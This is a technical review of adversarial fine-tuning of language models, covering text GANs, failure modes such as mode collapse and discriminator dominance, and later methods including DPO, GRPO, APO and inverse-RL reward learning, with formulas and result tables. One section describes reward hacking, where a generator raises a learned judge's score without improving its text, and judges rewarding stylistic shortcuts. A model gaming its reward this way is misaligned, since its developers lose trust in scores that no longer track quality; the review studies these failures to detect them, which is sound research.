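# Self-play and adversarial fine-tuning of language models, and whether the instabilities of text GANs return

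## How text GANs worked and why they failed

Adversarial fine-tuning trains a language model, the generator, alongside a second model, the judge, which learns to distinguish the generator's output from reference text. The reference text is the set of answers that the generator should come to match, and it may be written by people, including experts, or by a stronger model. Whenever the judge detects a difference, the generator's next updates shrink it, and further training of the judge then turns up another. The method is attractive because it needs only examples of good answers, so nobody has to specify what makes an answer good.

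Generative adversarial networks (GANs) introduced the adversarial scheme in 2014 and became very successful with images. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers tried many ways of adapting it to text, but by 2019 the evidence mostly favoured plain next-word training, which also took less compute. Since late 2023 several methods, including self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), have returned to the adversarial scheme with much larger models. Whether they have the same problems as text GANs depends on what caused those problems.

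### The game between generator and discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up a contest between two networks. The discriminator $D$ takes an item $x$ and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the reference data and not from the generator $G$. Write $p_{\text{data}}$ for the distribution of the reference data and $p_G$ for the distribution of the generator's output. Both networks then act on one quantity:

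$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

The first term is large when $D$ assigns a high probability to reference items, and the second is large when $D$ assigns a low probability to generated items. Discriminator updates increase the sum, and generator updates decrease it. Training alternates between the two, with $k$ discriminator steps for each generator step. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k=1$, which requires the least computation.

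What would a perfect discriminator output? Hold the generator fixed and look at a single text $x$. It contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_G(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives $p_{\text{data}}(x)/D(x) = p_G(x)/(1-D(x))$, and so

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_G(x)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_G(x)}.$$

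The right-hand expression is the log-density ratio. Most discriminators compute a raw score $s(x)$ and convert it to a probability with the sigmoid function, $D = \sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The raw score of an ideal discriminator is therefore the log-density ratio, shifted by a constant if the training set holds unequal numbers of the two kinds of text. With equal numbers, a text three times as likely under the reference distribution as under the generator gets $D = 0.75$ and a score of $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, while a text the generator produces three times too often gets a score of $-1.1$. The score thus measures how far, and in which direction, the generator's frequency for a text is off, which is the information needed to train the generator.

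When the two distributions match, every score is zero and $D$ is one half everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the only optimum, and that training reaches it if the discriminator is ideal at every step and the generator's distribution can change freely. Real networks meet neither condition. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) acknowledges that the proofs rest on convexity and do not cover real training, which changes the networks' parameters rather than the distributions directly.

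### Why a good discriminator gives little signal

The proof assumes the best possible discriminator, but in practice a strong discriminator can make the generator hard to train. Under the original loss, the generator minimises $\log(1-D)$ on its own samples. The slope of this loss with respect to the raw score $s$ has size $D$, so a sample that the discriminator confidently rejects produces almost no slope. Goodfellow and colleagues knew this and proposed minimising $-\log D$ instead, which has a slope of size $1-D$.

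| $D$ on a generated sample | Raw score $s$ | Slope under $\log(1-D)$ | Slope under $-\log D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | −9.2 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) measured the effect in an image GAN. They trained the GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes over the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator against it. The new discriminator sometimes reached full accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator whose images already looked good. Under the original loss, the gradient reaching the generator shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps.

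They also showed that, with the $-\log D$ fix, gradients grew in size and variance as the discriminator improved, and the updates made the images visibly worse. In a simplified model that treats the discriminator's errors as independent Gaussian noise, the updates have infinite variance. The loss also penalises the generator very little for leaving out parts of the data, because of the direction of the KL divergence it minimises.

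These theorems concern images, where real and generated data can occupy regions that hardly touch. A language model gives every possible string a probability above zero, so no discriminator can be perfect on text, but it can come very close when the texts are long. Suppose the reference distribution gives the generator's samples a log-probability that is, on average, 0.05 per token lower than the generator gives them. Over 200 tokens, the difference adds up to −10, and the ideal discriminator gives a text with that score a probability of about 0.00005 of being genuine. A generator can therefore match its target closely on each token and still have nearly all its full answers identified as generated. This is relevant to modern models, which are far better than the old ones but also write far longer texts.

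### Sampled words and SeqGAN

An image GAN passes the discriminator's gradient straight back into the generator. If a slightly brighter pixel would raise $D$, the generator's weights shift to brighten it. A language model instead computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary and draws one at random. Only the drawn token reaches the discriminator, and it can't be changed slightly, because no token lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Goodfellow and colleagues accepted in 2014 that their method could not handle discrete data for this reason.

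Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, went around the obstacle with reinforcement learning. They treated the generator as a policy that picks one token after another, and the discriminator's probability $D(x)$ as the reward for the finished text. The REINFORCE rule, a standard result from the 1990s, then gives the update:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[R(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

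The generator samples a text, and training raises that text's log-probability in proportion to its reward, the discriminator's score. The reward is just a number, so no gradient has to pass through the sampled words. But the feedback is less detailed than for an image generator, which learns from each sample how every pixel should change. The text generator gets only one score for a whole sentence. To score each part of the sentence, Yu and colleagues had the generator complete each prefix several times and averaged the discriminator's scores for the completions.

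SeqGAN's generator was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network widely used before transformers, and its discriminator was a convolutional network. Before adversarial training began, the generator was trained by ordinary maximum likelihood, and the discriminator was then trained on the generator's samples. For the main test, a randomly initialised LSTM called the "oracle" generated the reference text, 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens each. The text was meaningless, but the oracle's known probabilities allowed exact scoring of the samples. Their average negative log-likelihood under the oracle (lower is better) was 8.736 for SeqGAN, 9.038 for a likelihood-trained model and 10.310 for random tokens. Results on human-written text also looked good. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged 60 short poems, and they identified 60% of the real poems as human-written, compared with 54% of SeqGAN's and 42%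 of the likelihood-trained model's.

Yu and colleagues reported that training was sensitive to the balance between generator and discriminator updates. With many generator steps for each discriminator update, performance improved quickly, but the reward then became misleading because the discriminator had not kept up with the generator. Training the discriminator more in each round made the process more stable. They were looking for a discriminator accurate enough to give correct rewards, but not so accurate that its rewards became useless to the generator, as described in the previous section.

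### Two studies that tested the claims

SeqGAN's successors included RankGAN, MaliGAN and LeakGAN, and most of them adopted its oracle test for evaluation. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) pointed out that this test measures only how plausible each sample is, so a model that writes one very likely sequence again and again gets an excellent score.

Caccia and colleagues took a plain likelihood-trained model and lowered its sampling temperature, a number that divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities. A temperature below 1 favors the likeliest tokens, so samples get better but more alike. The model was compared with text GANs on the oracle score, a measure GAN researchers had chosen, where lower is better. After several years of work on adversarial training, the published scores were 8.74 for SeqGAN, 7.04 for LeakGAN and 6.91 for the best of the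 others. The likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at temperature 1, but it beat all the GANs with 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001, by which point it was repeating a single sequence.

They argued that the fair way to compare models is to sample each one at many temperatures, plot quality against variety, and see whose curve lies outside the others. To give GANs their best chance, they built one on SeqGAN's design with optional improvements from other papers, including rewards at every token, a learned baseline, an entropy bonus, and likelihood updates between the adversarial ones. For each dataset, they tried 300 combinations of settings for the GAN and 50 for the likelihood-trained model. They took figures for the older GANs from *Neural Text Generation* (2018), a survey by the developers of SeqGAN and LeakGAN. The main real-world reference text was EMNLP2017 News, a set of news sentences written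 by people, and the table gives two of their scores on it. BLEU-5 measures how much the five-word sequences in generated text overlap with held-out real text, so higher is better. Self-BLEU-5 measures how much the generated sentences overlap with each other, so lower means more variety.

| Source of the sentences | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
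| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood-trained, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The likelihood-trained model beats LeakGAN on both quality and variety. SeqGAN's sentences are more varied but much worse, so comparing it with the likelihood-trained model requires the whole curve of quality against variety. Caccia and colleagues found that likelihood training outperformed every GAN that relied on reinforcement learning, at every level of variety, on both the oracle task and the news data. Their best GANs had the most pretraining and the smallest learning rate, so adversarial training had changed them least. The generator's entropy fell sharply as soon as the adversarial phase began, and most of the official code they tried was prone to "extreme mode collapse".

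Both sides of this dispute accept that BLEU is a weak measure. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model using only the previous four words gets near-perfect BLEU with sentences that make no sense. The paper also remains the best case made for text GANs. Its model, ScratchGAN, used no likelihood pretraining. Earlier attempts without pretraining had barely beaten random output, because a discriminator that reads whole sentences easily rejects every early sample. ScratchGAN's discriminator scored every prefix as the sentence grew, and gave the generator a reward of $2D-1$ for each token. Very large batches (512 sentences for the news data, 768 for Wikipedia text) averaged out the noise in the updates, and several kinds of regularisation kept the discriminator from memorising its training set. Of these, the large batches helped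 most.

ScratchGAN scored 0.015 on the news data, against 0.084 for a SeqGAN-like model without pretraining, on a measure that compares real and generated sentences as points in an embedding space (lower is better). With good settings fixed, none of 50 training runs from different random seeds diverged or collapsed, which counters the claim that adversarial training on text is inherently unstable. But ScratchGAN's perplexity on held-out news, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, was 154, against 42 for the likelihood-trained model. Its samples also read strangely, such as one that begins "We are pleased for the trust and it was incredible".

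ScratchGAN did slightly better than likelihood training on the embedding measure, but the likelihood-trained model looked more varied on language-model scores. In a later revision of their paper, Caccia and colleagues cite ScratchGAN as confirming their own result, which slightly overstates the support, since the result holds on only one of the two measures. A reasonable reading is that ScratchGAN roughly tied with likelihood training on quality, did worse on coverage, and was considerably harder to train.

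De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also show that if the reward in the REINFORCE rule is the density ratio $p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_\theta(x)$, the expected update is exactly that of likelihood training. This ratio can be computed from an ideal discriminator's output, so an ideal discriminator provides nothing that likelihood training lacks. Any advantage must come from how an imperfect discriminator generalises. After training on real and generated text, it can score texts that appear in no dataset, including the generator's own mistakes, whereas likelihood training uses only the texts in its dataset. This is still the best argument for adversarial training, and these experiments neither established it nor ruled it out. The models were small, the task was to write single sentences with no prompt, and the training sets were tiny by present standards.

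### Five failures to look for

The history of text GANs shows five ways that a method that pairs a generator with a judge can fail. Each failure has a measurable symptom, but papers on the newer methods mostly report only some of these symptoms.

The table of slopes shows discriminator dominance, in which the generator's learning signal vanishes. High discriminator accuracy is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the signal is gone. If two samples get probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0003, their rewards differ by only 0.0002 when the probabilities are used as rewards, but their raw scores are −9.2 and −8.1, which is a usable gap. The measurements to monitor are therefore the spread of rewards among several samples for the same prompt and the size of the generator's updates. If accuracy is close to 100% and the spread has shrunk to the level of noise, learning has stopped.

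High-variance rewards are another problem. REINFORCE estimates its update from a handful of samples, each scored with a single number, so the estimate may point in almost any direction. The problem shows up when runs that differ only in their random seed disagree, or when results depend on the batch size. ScratchGAN set a standard here by using 50 seeds, and a single good training curve is weak evidence by comparison.

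Cycling has the simplest mathematics. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to minimise the product $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. The solution is $x=y=0$. But if both take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, $x$ becomes $x-\eta y$ and $y$ becomes $y+\eta x$. The players then spiral away from the solution, and their squared distance from it grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ at every step. In a text model, the generator would abandon a pattern when the judge learned to detect it, switch to another, and return to the first once the judge could no longer detect it. One can test for this by running the current judge on stored output from earlier rounds and checking whether it still classifies that output as generated. For image GANs, the survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) links the $-\log D$ loss to oscillating training. There is little evidence about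 cycling in text GANs. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried the usual remedy, training against past versions of both networks, but it didn't help, perhaps because forgetting was not what limited their results.

Reward hacking occurs when the judge's score rises but the text does not improve. Goodfellow and colleagues identified the underlying cause in 2014. A classifier can assign an input to a category with great confidence even when the input has none of the features a person would use to recognise that category, and a generator trained to raise the score may well find such inputs. Reward hacking can be detected by a gap between the judge's score and a measure not used in training, such as human ratings, a separate judge or a check for correct answers.

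Mode collapse is the loss of variety that Caccia and colleagues repeatedly found. Entropy falls, samples for the same prompt resemble each other, and held-out reference text becomes less likely under the model. A quality score alone won't detect this loss and may even rise. An evaluation has to compare the tuned model with the untuned model at a lower temperature, because lowering the temperature reduces variety in the same way without further training.

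### What had changed by 2023

The most obvious change since the text GANs is the generator. Text GANs started from random weights or from an LSTM with some likelihood training on the same small corpus. Developers now start from a transformer pretrained on an enormous body of text, so there is no early phase in which every sample is gibberish. The next step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to give high probability to reference answers. For a prompt $x$ with reference answer $y$, the loss is $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. This is the likelihood training that beat the GANs, now conditioned on a prompt, and it is the baseline that any adversarial method has to beat.

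Learned judges had meanwhile come back by another road. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model $r$ learns to score the preferred answer $y_w$ above the other one, $y_l$. The usual loss is the Bradley–Terry loss,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that a person prefers the first answer. With equal scores the loss is 0.69, and with a lead of 3 it is down to 0.05. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes the order of work: first the reward model learns from the human comparisons, then it serves to train the policy. In that second stage the reward model usually stays frozen. Freezing turns the two-player game into an ordinary optimisation problem, so the generator cannot chase a moving judge in circles. It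 also means that nothing corrects the judge when the generator finds an answer that it overrates.

The standard protection against that is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a fixed earlier model. The field calls this earlier model the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it has nothing to do with reference text. Training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi_\theta$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible policy has a closed form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

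$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for $r$ and put the result into the objective. What remains is $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi^*$, and that is largest when the two are equal. Take two answers that the earlier model gives equally often, with rewards 1 and 0. At $\beta=1$ the better one ends up with 73% of the probability, and at $\beta=0.1$ with 99.995%. So a small $\beta$ can wipe out variety with no adversary in sight.

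If the judge is an ideal discriminator between reference text and the output of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, its raw score is $\log(p_{\text{data}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. When this score is the reward and $\beta=1$, the exponential turns it back into the ratio, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels, and the optimal policy is $p_{\text{data}}$. One round of training against one frozen discriminator would then be enough, with no need for an adversarial game. With $\beta=\tfrac12$ the optimal policy overshoots $p_{\text{data}}$ and is proportional to $p_{\text{data}}^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $\beta=2$ it stops partway from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to $p_{\text{data}}$. Real discriminators are not ideal, especially on texts unlike those they were trained on, but the calculation explains why several newer methods train in a few long rounds, each against the previous version of the model, whereas text GANs alternated between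 generator and discriminator after every step.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used the same closed form to get rid of the separate reward model. Solved for the reward, the formula reads $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry loss needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z$ terms cancel, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers with

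$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big),\qquad\text{where}\quad \rho(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

In DPO, the log-ratio between the policy and its earlier version replaces the judge. Training uses no sampling or reinforcement learning, which removes the high-variance rewards. One weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. The DPO paper leaves open what over-optimisation of the reward looks like when no explicit reward exists.

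When training does use sampling, a common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train an extra network to predict the policy's expected reward, so that an answer does not get credit just because its prompt was easy. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the advantage, the number that multiplies an answer's update, as the answer's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO also limits the size of each policy change and applies a KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds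 that GRPO is often run with far more samples per prompt than earlier methods, because an answer's advantage is computed entirely by comparison with the rest of its group.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters a great deal when the judge is a discriminator. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing from the group, which is the extreme case of dominance. If the rewards are 0.0001 and 0.0003, GRPO turns them into −1 and +1, or close to it, depending on the small constant that implementations add to the denominator. This preserves a signal that SeqGAN would have lost. But it also amplifies score differences that are only discriminator noise, and the generator then takes a full-sized step in a random direction.

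## Reward models trained to separate reference answers from the model's own

A frozen reward model can become less reliable as the language model changes. It was trained on people's comparisons of answers from an earlier model, so its scores are most reliable for similar answers. Training moves the language model towards answers that score well, and after enough updates its answers are unlike any that people compared. The usual remedy is to pay people to compare the new answers, which is slow and must be repeated after the next stretch of training.

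Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, tried to keep the reward model current without new comparisons. Their method, APO, needs a set of good answers collected once. After each update, the language model writes new answers to the same prompts, and the reward model learns to score the good answers above the new ones. This makes the reward model a discriminator again. But the good answers differ from the language model's in style as well as quality, and the reward model may learn to tell them apart by either.

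### The APO objective

APO sets the reward model $r_\phi$ against the language model $\pi_\theta$:

$$\min_{r_\phi}\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{P_\theta(x,y)}[r_\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{gold}}(x,y)}[r_\phi(x,y)]$$

$$\text{s.t.}\quad \mathrm{KL}[P(y\succ\tilde y\mid x)\,\|\,Q_\phi(y\succ\tilde y\mid x)]<\eta_2,\qquad \mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]<\eta_1$$

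Here $P_\theta$ pairs prompts with the language model's own answers, and $P_{\text{gold}}$ pairs them with the reference answers, which Cheng and colleagues call "golden". The language model raises the expression by writing answers with higher rewards. The reward model lowers it by widening the reward gap between golden answers and the language model's.

The constraint with $\eta_1$ is the usual limit on how far the policy may move from an earlier model. The constraint with $\eta_2$ is unusual because it limits the reward model, which may push golden and sampled answers apart only as far as it still predicts human comparisons. Here $P$ is the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $\tilde y$, and $Q_\phi$ is the reward model's Bradley–Terry estimate of that probability, $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,\tilde y))$. Without some such limit, the reward model could widen the gap indefinitely by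 scaling up every score. Wasserstein GANs, a 2017 variant with an objective of the same form, cap how steeply the score can change. APO has no such cap, but its reward models get about a third of the human comparisons wrong, and scaling up the scores increases the penalty for those errors.

For stability, the training code replaces the raw gap with a Bradley–Terry loss. The constraint on the judge becomes a second Bradley–Terry loss, because the KL divergence from $P$ to $Q_\phi$ equals that loss on human comparisons minus a constant:

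$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_{\text{gold}})-r_\phi(x,y_s)\big)\;-\;\beta_2\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The answer $y_s$ is sampled from the current model, and a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. If one of two answers $a$ and $b$ is golden and the other is sampled, the odds that $a$ is the golden one are $p_{\text{gold}}(a)\,\pi_\theta(b)$ to $p_{\text{gold}}(b)\,\pi_\theta(a)$. The first term fits $r(a)-r(b)$ to the logarithm of these odds, so its ideal reward is $\log(p_{\text{gold}}/\pi_\theta)$ plus a constant for each prompt. On its own, this term would train an ordinary GAN discriminator. The second term pulls the scores towards what people prefer, and $\beta_2$ sets the balance between the two terms.

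The reward model trains for one epoch, a full pass over the training prompts, while the language model is frozen. The language model then trains for one epoch while the reward model is frozen. Each round's reward model starts from the pretrained LLaMA-7B, not from the previous round's reward model. At the batch size Cheng and colleagues used, the language model takes about 500 updates before it gets a new reward model, whereas text GANs switched between training the generator and the discriminator every few updates.

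The language model can be updated on its turn with any method that works with a reward model. Cheng and colleagues tried three: rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring of four sampled answers; RRHF, a ranking loss that makes higher-scoring answers likelier than lower-scoring ones; and DPO. Only DPO has the KL penalty built in. With rejection sampling, the model stays near its starting point mostly because each training answer is picked from only four of its own samples. Picking the best of $N$ samples shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, which is about 0.64 for $N=4$.

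### What the APO experiments compare

The prompts and human comparisons came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, in which people marked the better of two replies to a dialogue. The reward model got 20,000 prompts with their comparisons, and the language model got 66,000 prompts. The language models were Alpaca-7B and Alpaca2, the paper's name for a LLaMA-2 7B fine-tuned on the same instructions as Alpaca-7B.

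GPT-4 wrote most of what Cheng and colleagues call "golden human responses" in their conclusion, as they acknowledge among the limitations. For 1,700 prompts, they used the better of the two original HH replies. For about 5,000 others, the request to GPT-4 failed because the dialogue broke OpenAI's content rules, so they chose at random from a few refusals they had written themselves. Up to a quarter of the reference text may therefore consist of the same few paragraphs, which a classifier can recognise from their opening words.

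The table gives average scores on the HH test prompts after one round of training. The scores come from a separate reward model trained on the whole HH training set and two other preference datasets.

| Training method | Alpaca, fixed reward model | Alpaca, APO | Alpaca2, fixed reward model | Alpaca2, APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 1.546 | 1.610 | 1.582 | 1.623 |
| RRHF | 1.719 | 1.988 | 2.201 | 2.302 |
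| DPO | 2.345 | 2.614 | 2.445 | 2.633 |

The APO versions did better in every comparison. When used with DPO, APO also raised the share of answers preferred to those of the untuned Alpaca2 from 68.9% to 74.2%. Human evaluators who compared answers to 100 prompts favoured the APO versions too.

It is much less clear that the adversarial game caused the improvement. The fixed reward model was trained only on human comparisons, while APO's was also trained on 20,000 golden answers from GPT-4. In a single round, APO's reward model is also fixed, because it is trained once on samples from the initial model and never on samples from the model that results. The table therefore shows that GPT-4's answers are useful extra data for a reward model, but it provides no evidence about whether updating the reward model helps.

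Only rejection sampling ran for three rounds. APO's lead over the fixed reward model grew over those rounds, as expected if fixed reward models go stale. But the fixed model also hadn't been trained on the golden answers, so staleness may not explain the lead. Freezing APO's own first reward model for all three rounds would settle the matter, but that comparison came only in later work on generative adversarial distillation. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure staleness directly. They tested each reward model on HH comparisons, whose answers never change. Accuracy rose from 63.0% for the fixed model to 66.7% for the first APO model, then to 67.1% and 67.6%, so most of the gain came before there was any shift to adapt to.

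A baseline that simply fine-tunes on the golden answers scored 2.179 with Alpaca and 2.310 with Alpaca2. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the golden answers help more when used in APO. This is true of APO with DPO, but for both models, DPO with the fixed reward model had already beaten the baseline without any golden answers. APO with RRHF scored lower than the baseline on Alpaca and about the same on Alpaca2. APO with rejection sampling, the only version run for more than one round, started well below the baseline.

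The ablations are more informative about stability. When Cheng and colleagues dropped the human comparisons from the reward model's loss, leaving a pure discriminator between golden and sampled answers, its accuracy on human comparisons fell to 56.6%, where guessing gives 50%. They judged it too poor to train a language model with. They also tried updating one reward model from round to round instead of restarting it each time, which is how a GAN trains its discriminator. This version gave the best language model in the second round but failed in the third, when its predicted probabilities on human comparisons missed the true frequencies by 9 percentage points on average, compared with 3 for the restarted model. It had become overconfident, which restarting each round seems to have prevented.

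### Style as a shortcut

A judge that can tell GPT-4 from Alpaca may still predict human preferences poorly, because a stylistic habit can affect its score more than the quality of the answer does. As a made-up example, suppose GPT-4 follows the instruction in 90% of its answers and Alpaca in 60%, while GPT-4 opens 50% of its answers with a stock phrase that Alpaca uses in 1%. If the two habits are independent, following the instruction adds 1.8 to an ideal discriminator's log-density ratio, and the stock phrase adds 4.6. An answer that opens with the phrase but ignores the instruction therefore scores higher than one that follows the instruction without using the phrase.

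A full adversarial game would correct this. Once the generator used the phrase as often as GPT-4, the phrase would no longer raise an answer's score, and the discriminator's scores would depend mainly on quality. A method that freezes its discriminator, or replaces it only two or three times, may stop while the discriminator still rewards the phrase.

For this reason, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) chose the two classes differently in *Inverse-RLignment*. The title refers to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. They compare two KL divergences. SFT minimises the forward divergence, which penalises a model for giving low probability to any demonstrated answer, so the model spreads its probability over all of them. The reverse divergence penalises a model for writing answers that the demonstrator would not. Minimising it requires the demonstrator's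 probabilities, which are unknown, but a discriminator's raw score can estimate the log ratio between the demonstrator's probabilities and the model's.

That derivation leads to a GAN, but Sun and van der Schaar don't build one because they consider adversarial training unstable and compute-intensive. Instead, they train a classifier once and never train a generator against it. For each prompt, the fine-tuned model samples several answers, and the classifier picks the one with the highest score.

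They compared three ways of choosing the classifier's positive and negative examples. The obvious one uses demonstrations as positives and the initial model's answers as negatives, but the classifier can then rely on verb choice or formatting that marks the demonstrator. Taking the negatives from the fine-tuned model should be worse still, because fine-tuning has closed much of the gap in quality and more of the remaining difference comes from who wrote the answer. Their own proposal uses the fine-tuned model's answers as positives and the initial model's answers as negatives, with no demonstrations in the classifier's data. Both sets of answers come from the same model, before and after training, so the classifier has to separate them by what the training changed.

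With that choice the ideal score is $\log(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the initial model. Both probabilities can be computed without a classifier, so the classifier adds no information about the demonstrations beyond what SFT had already captured. Instead, it extends the change that SFT made. If this score serves as the reward, with $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ as the policy to stay close to and $\beta=1$, the closed-form optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}^2/\pi_0$. For example, if fine-tuning raised the share of answers that give reasons for a refusal from 20% to 60%, the optimum raises it to 90%, whatever the demonstrator's share was. This is how the method can outscore its own demonstrations, but it also amplifies any undesirable behavior that fine-tuning made more common.

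The experiments again used HH prompts. GPT-4 wrote 42,700 demonstrations for helpfulness and 25,600 for harmlessness, where its content filter had blocked many prompts. The models were small, GPT-2 for harmlessness and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness. Of the three ways of filling the classes, Sun and van der Schaar's proposal got the highest win rates and scores from publicly available reward models. GPT-4 then compared the selected answers with two alternatives and judged some of the comparisons to be ties.

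| Answers picked by the classifier, against | Harmlessness: won / lost | Helpfulness: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer from the fine-tuned model | 68% / 18% | 93% / 3% |
| Answers picked by a reward model trained on human comparisons | 42% / 23% | 32% / 38% |

A classifier trained without human comparisons does about as well as one trained on them, slightly better for harmlessness and slightly worse for helpfulness. This is impressive, though GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the outcome. The public reward models are also somewhat suspect. On harmlessness, they gave GPT-4's demonstrations an average of 1.704, compared with 1.785 for the fine-tuned GPT-2 and 2.333 for the best of 50 samples. A metric on which GPT-2 beats GPT-4 measures something narrower than the quality of answers, and Sun and van der Schaar note that GPT-4 refused to answer some of the harmful test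 prompts.

Choosing the best of several samples also puts little optimization pressure on the reward model. Sun and van der Schaar describe their comparison as a stress test at a divergence of about 10 from the fine-tuned model. But their tables list at most 50 samples, and by the formula above, the best of 50 can reach a divergence of only 2.9.

### Token-level rewards from expert reasoning

Reasoning problems offer another way to stop a classifier from learning to rely on style, because they have right answers. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge on worked solutions and kept updating it while the language model learned. Their method, R-AIRL, is much closer to a text GAN than the selection scheme is.

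The first version, from October 2025, labelled the expert's solutions positive and the model's negative. The current version labels a solution by the model positive if its final answer matches the expert's, and negative otherwise. The researchers also corrupt some of the expert's solutions, for instance by changing a number or flipping an arithmetic sign, and label the results negative. Both classes therefore contain text from the model and the expert, so a classifier that recognised only the author would now be wrong much of the time. The first version also used corrupted solutions, and removing them lowered the accuracy of a Llama 3.1 8B model from 49% to 31%.

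When the expert's final answer is correct, comparing answers with it is the same check that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics uses. This labelling is therefore only partly free of an outside verifier, though Fanconi and colleagues describe it as free of any. In the October 2025 version of their paper, GRPO with that check as its reward brought Qwen2.5-7B to 88%, and the current version's learned reward brings the same model to 86%. On that evidence, the learned judge doesn't improve on the answer check as a training signal for arithmetic. It is more useful after training, for questions without a supplied answer.

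The judge gives a probability at each token it scores, and the corresponding raw score is the reward. Fanconi and colleagues compared a sparse judge, which scores only the last token, an interval judge, which scores every fifteenth token, and a dense judge, which scores every token. For sparse and interval rewards, each score also applies to the unscored tokens before it. The method then averages the rewards over each solution, and GRPO compares these averages within a group of samples and gives every token in a solution the same advantage. Even with a dense judge, therefore, training can't penalize a faulty step more than the other steps in the same solution. The density of the scores only affects how the solution's average is calculated.

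The judge trained alone for 250 steps before the language model's first update, and then the two alternated. The test problems came from three datasets. People wrote the demonstrations for GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Language models wrote the demonstrations for MMLU-Pro's science questions and MedReason's clinical questions, and doctors checked the clinical set. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly with a single sample.

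| Dataset | Model | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
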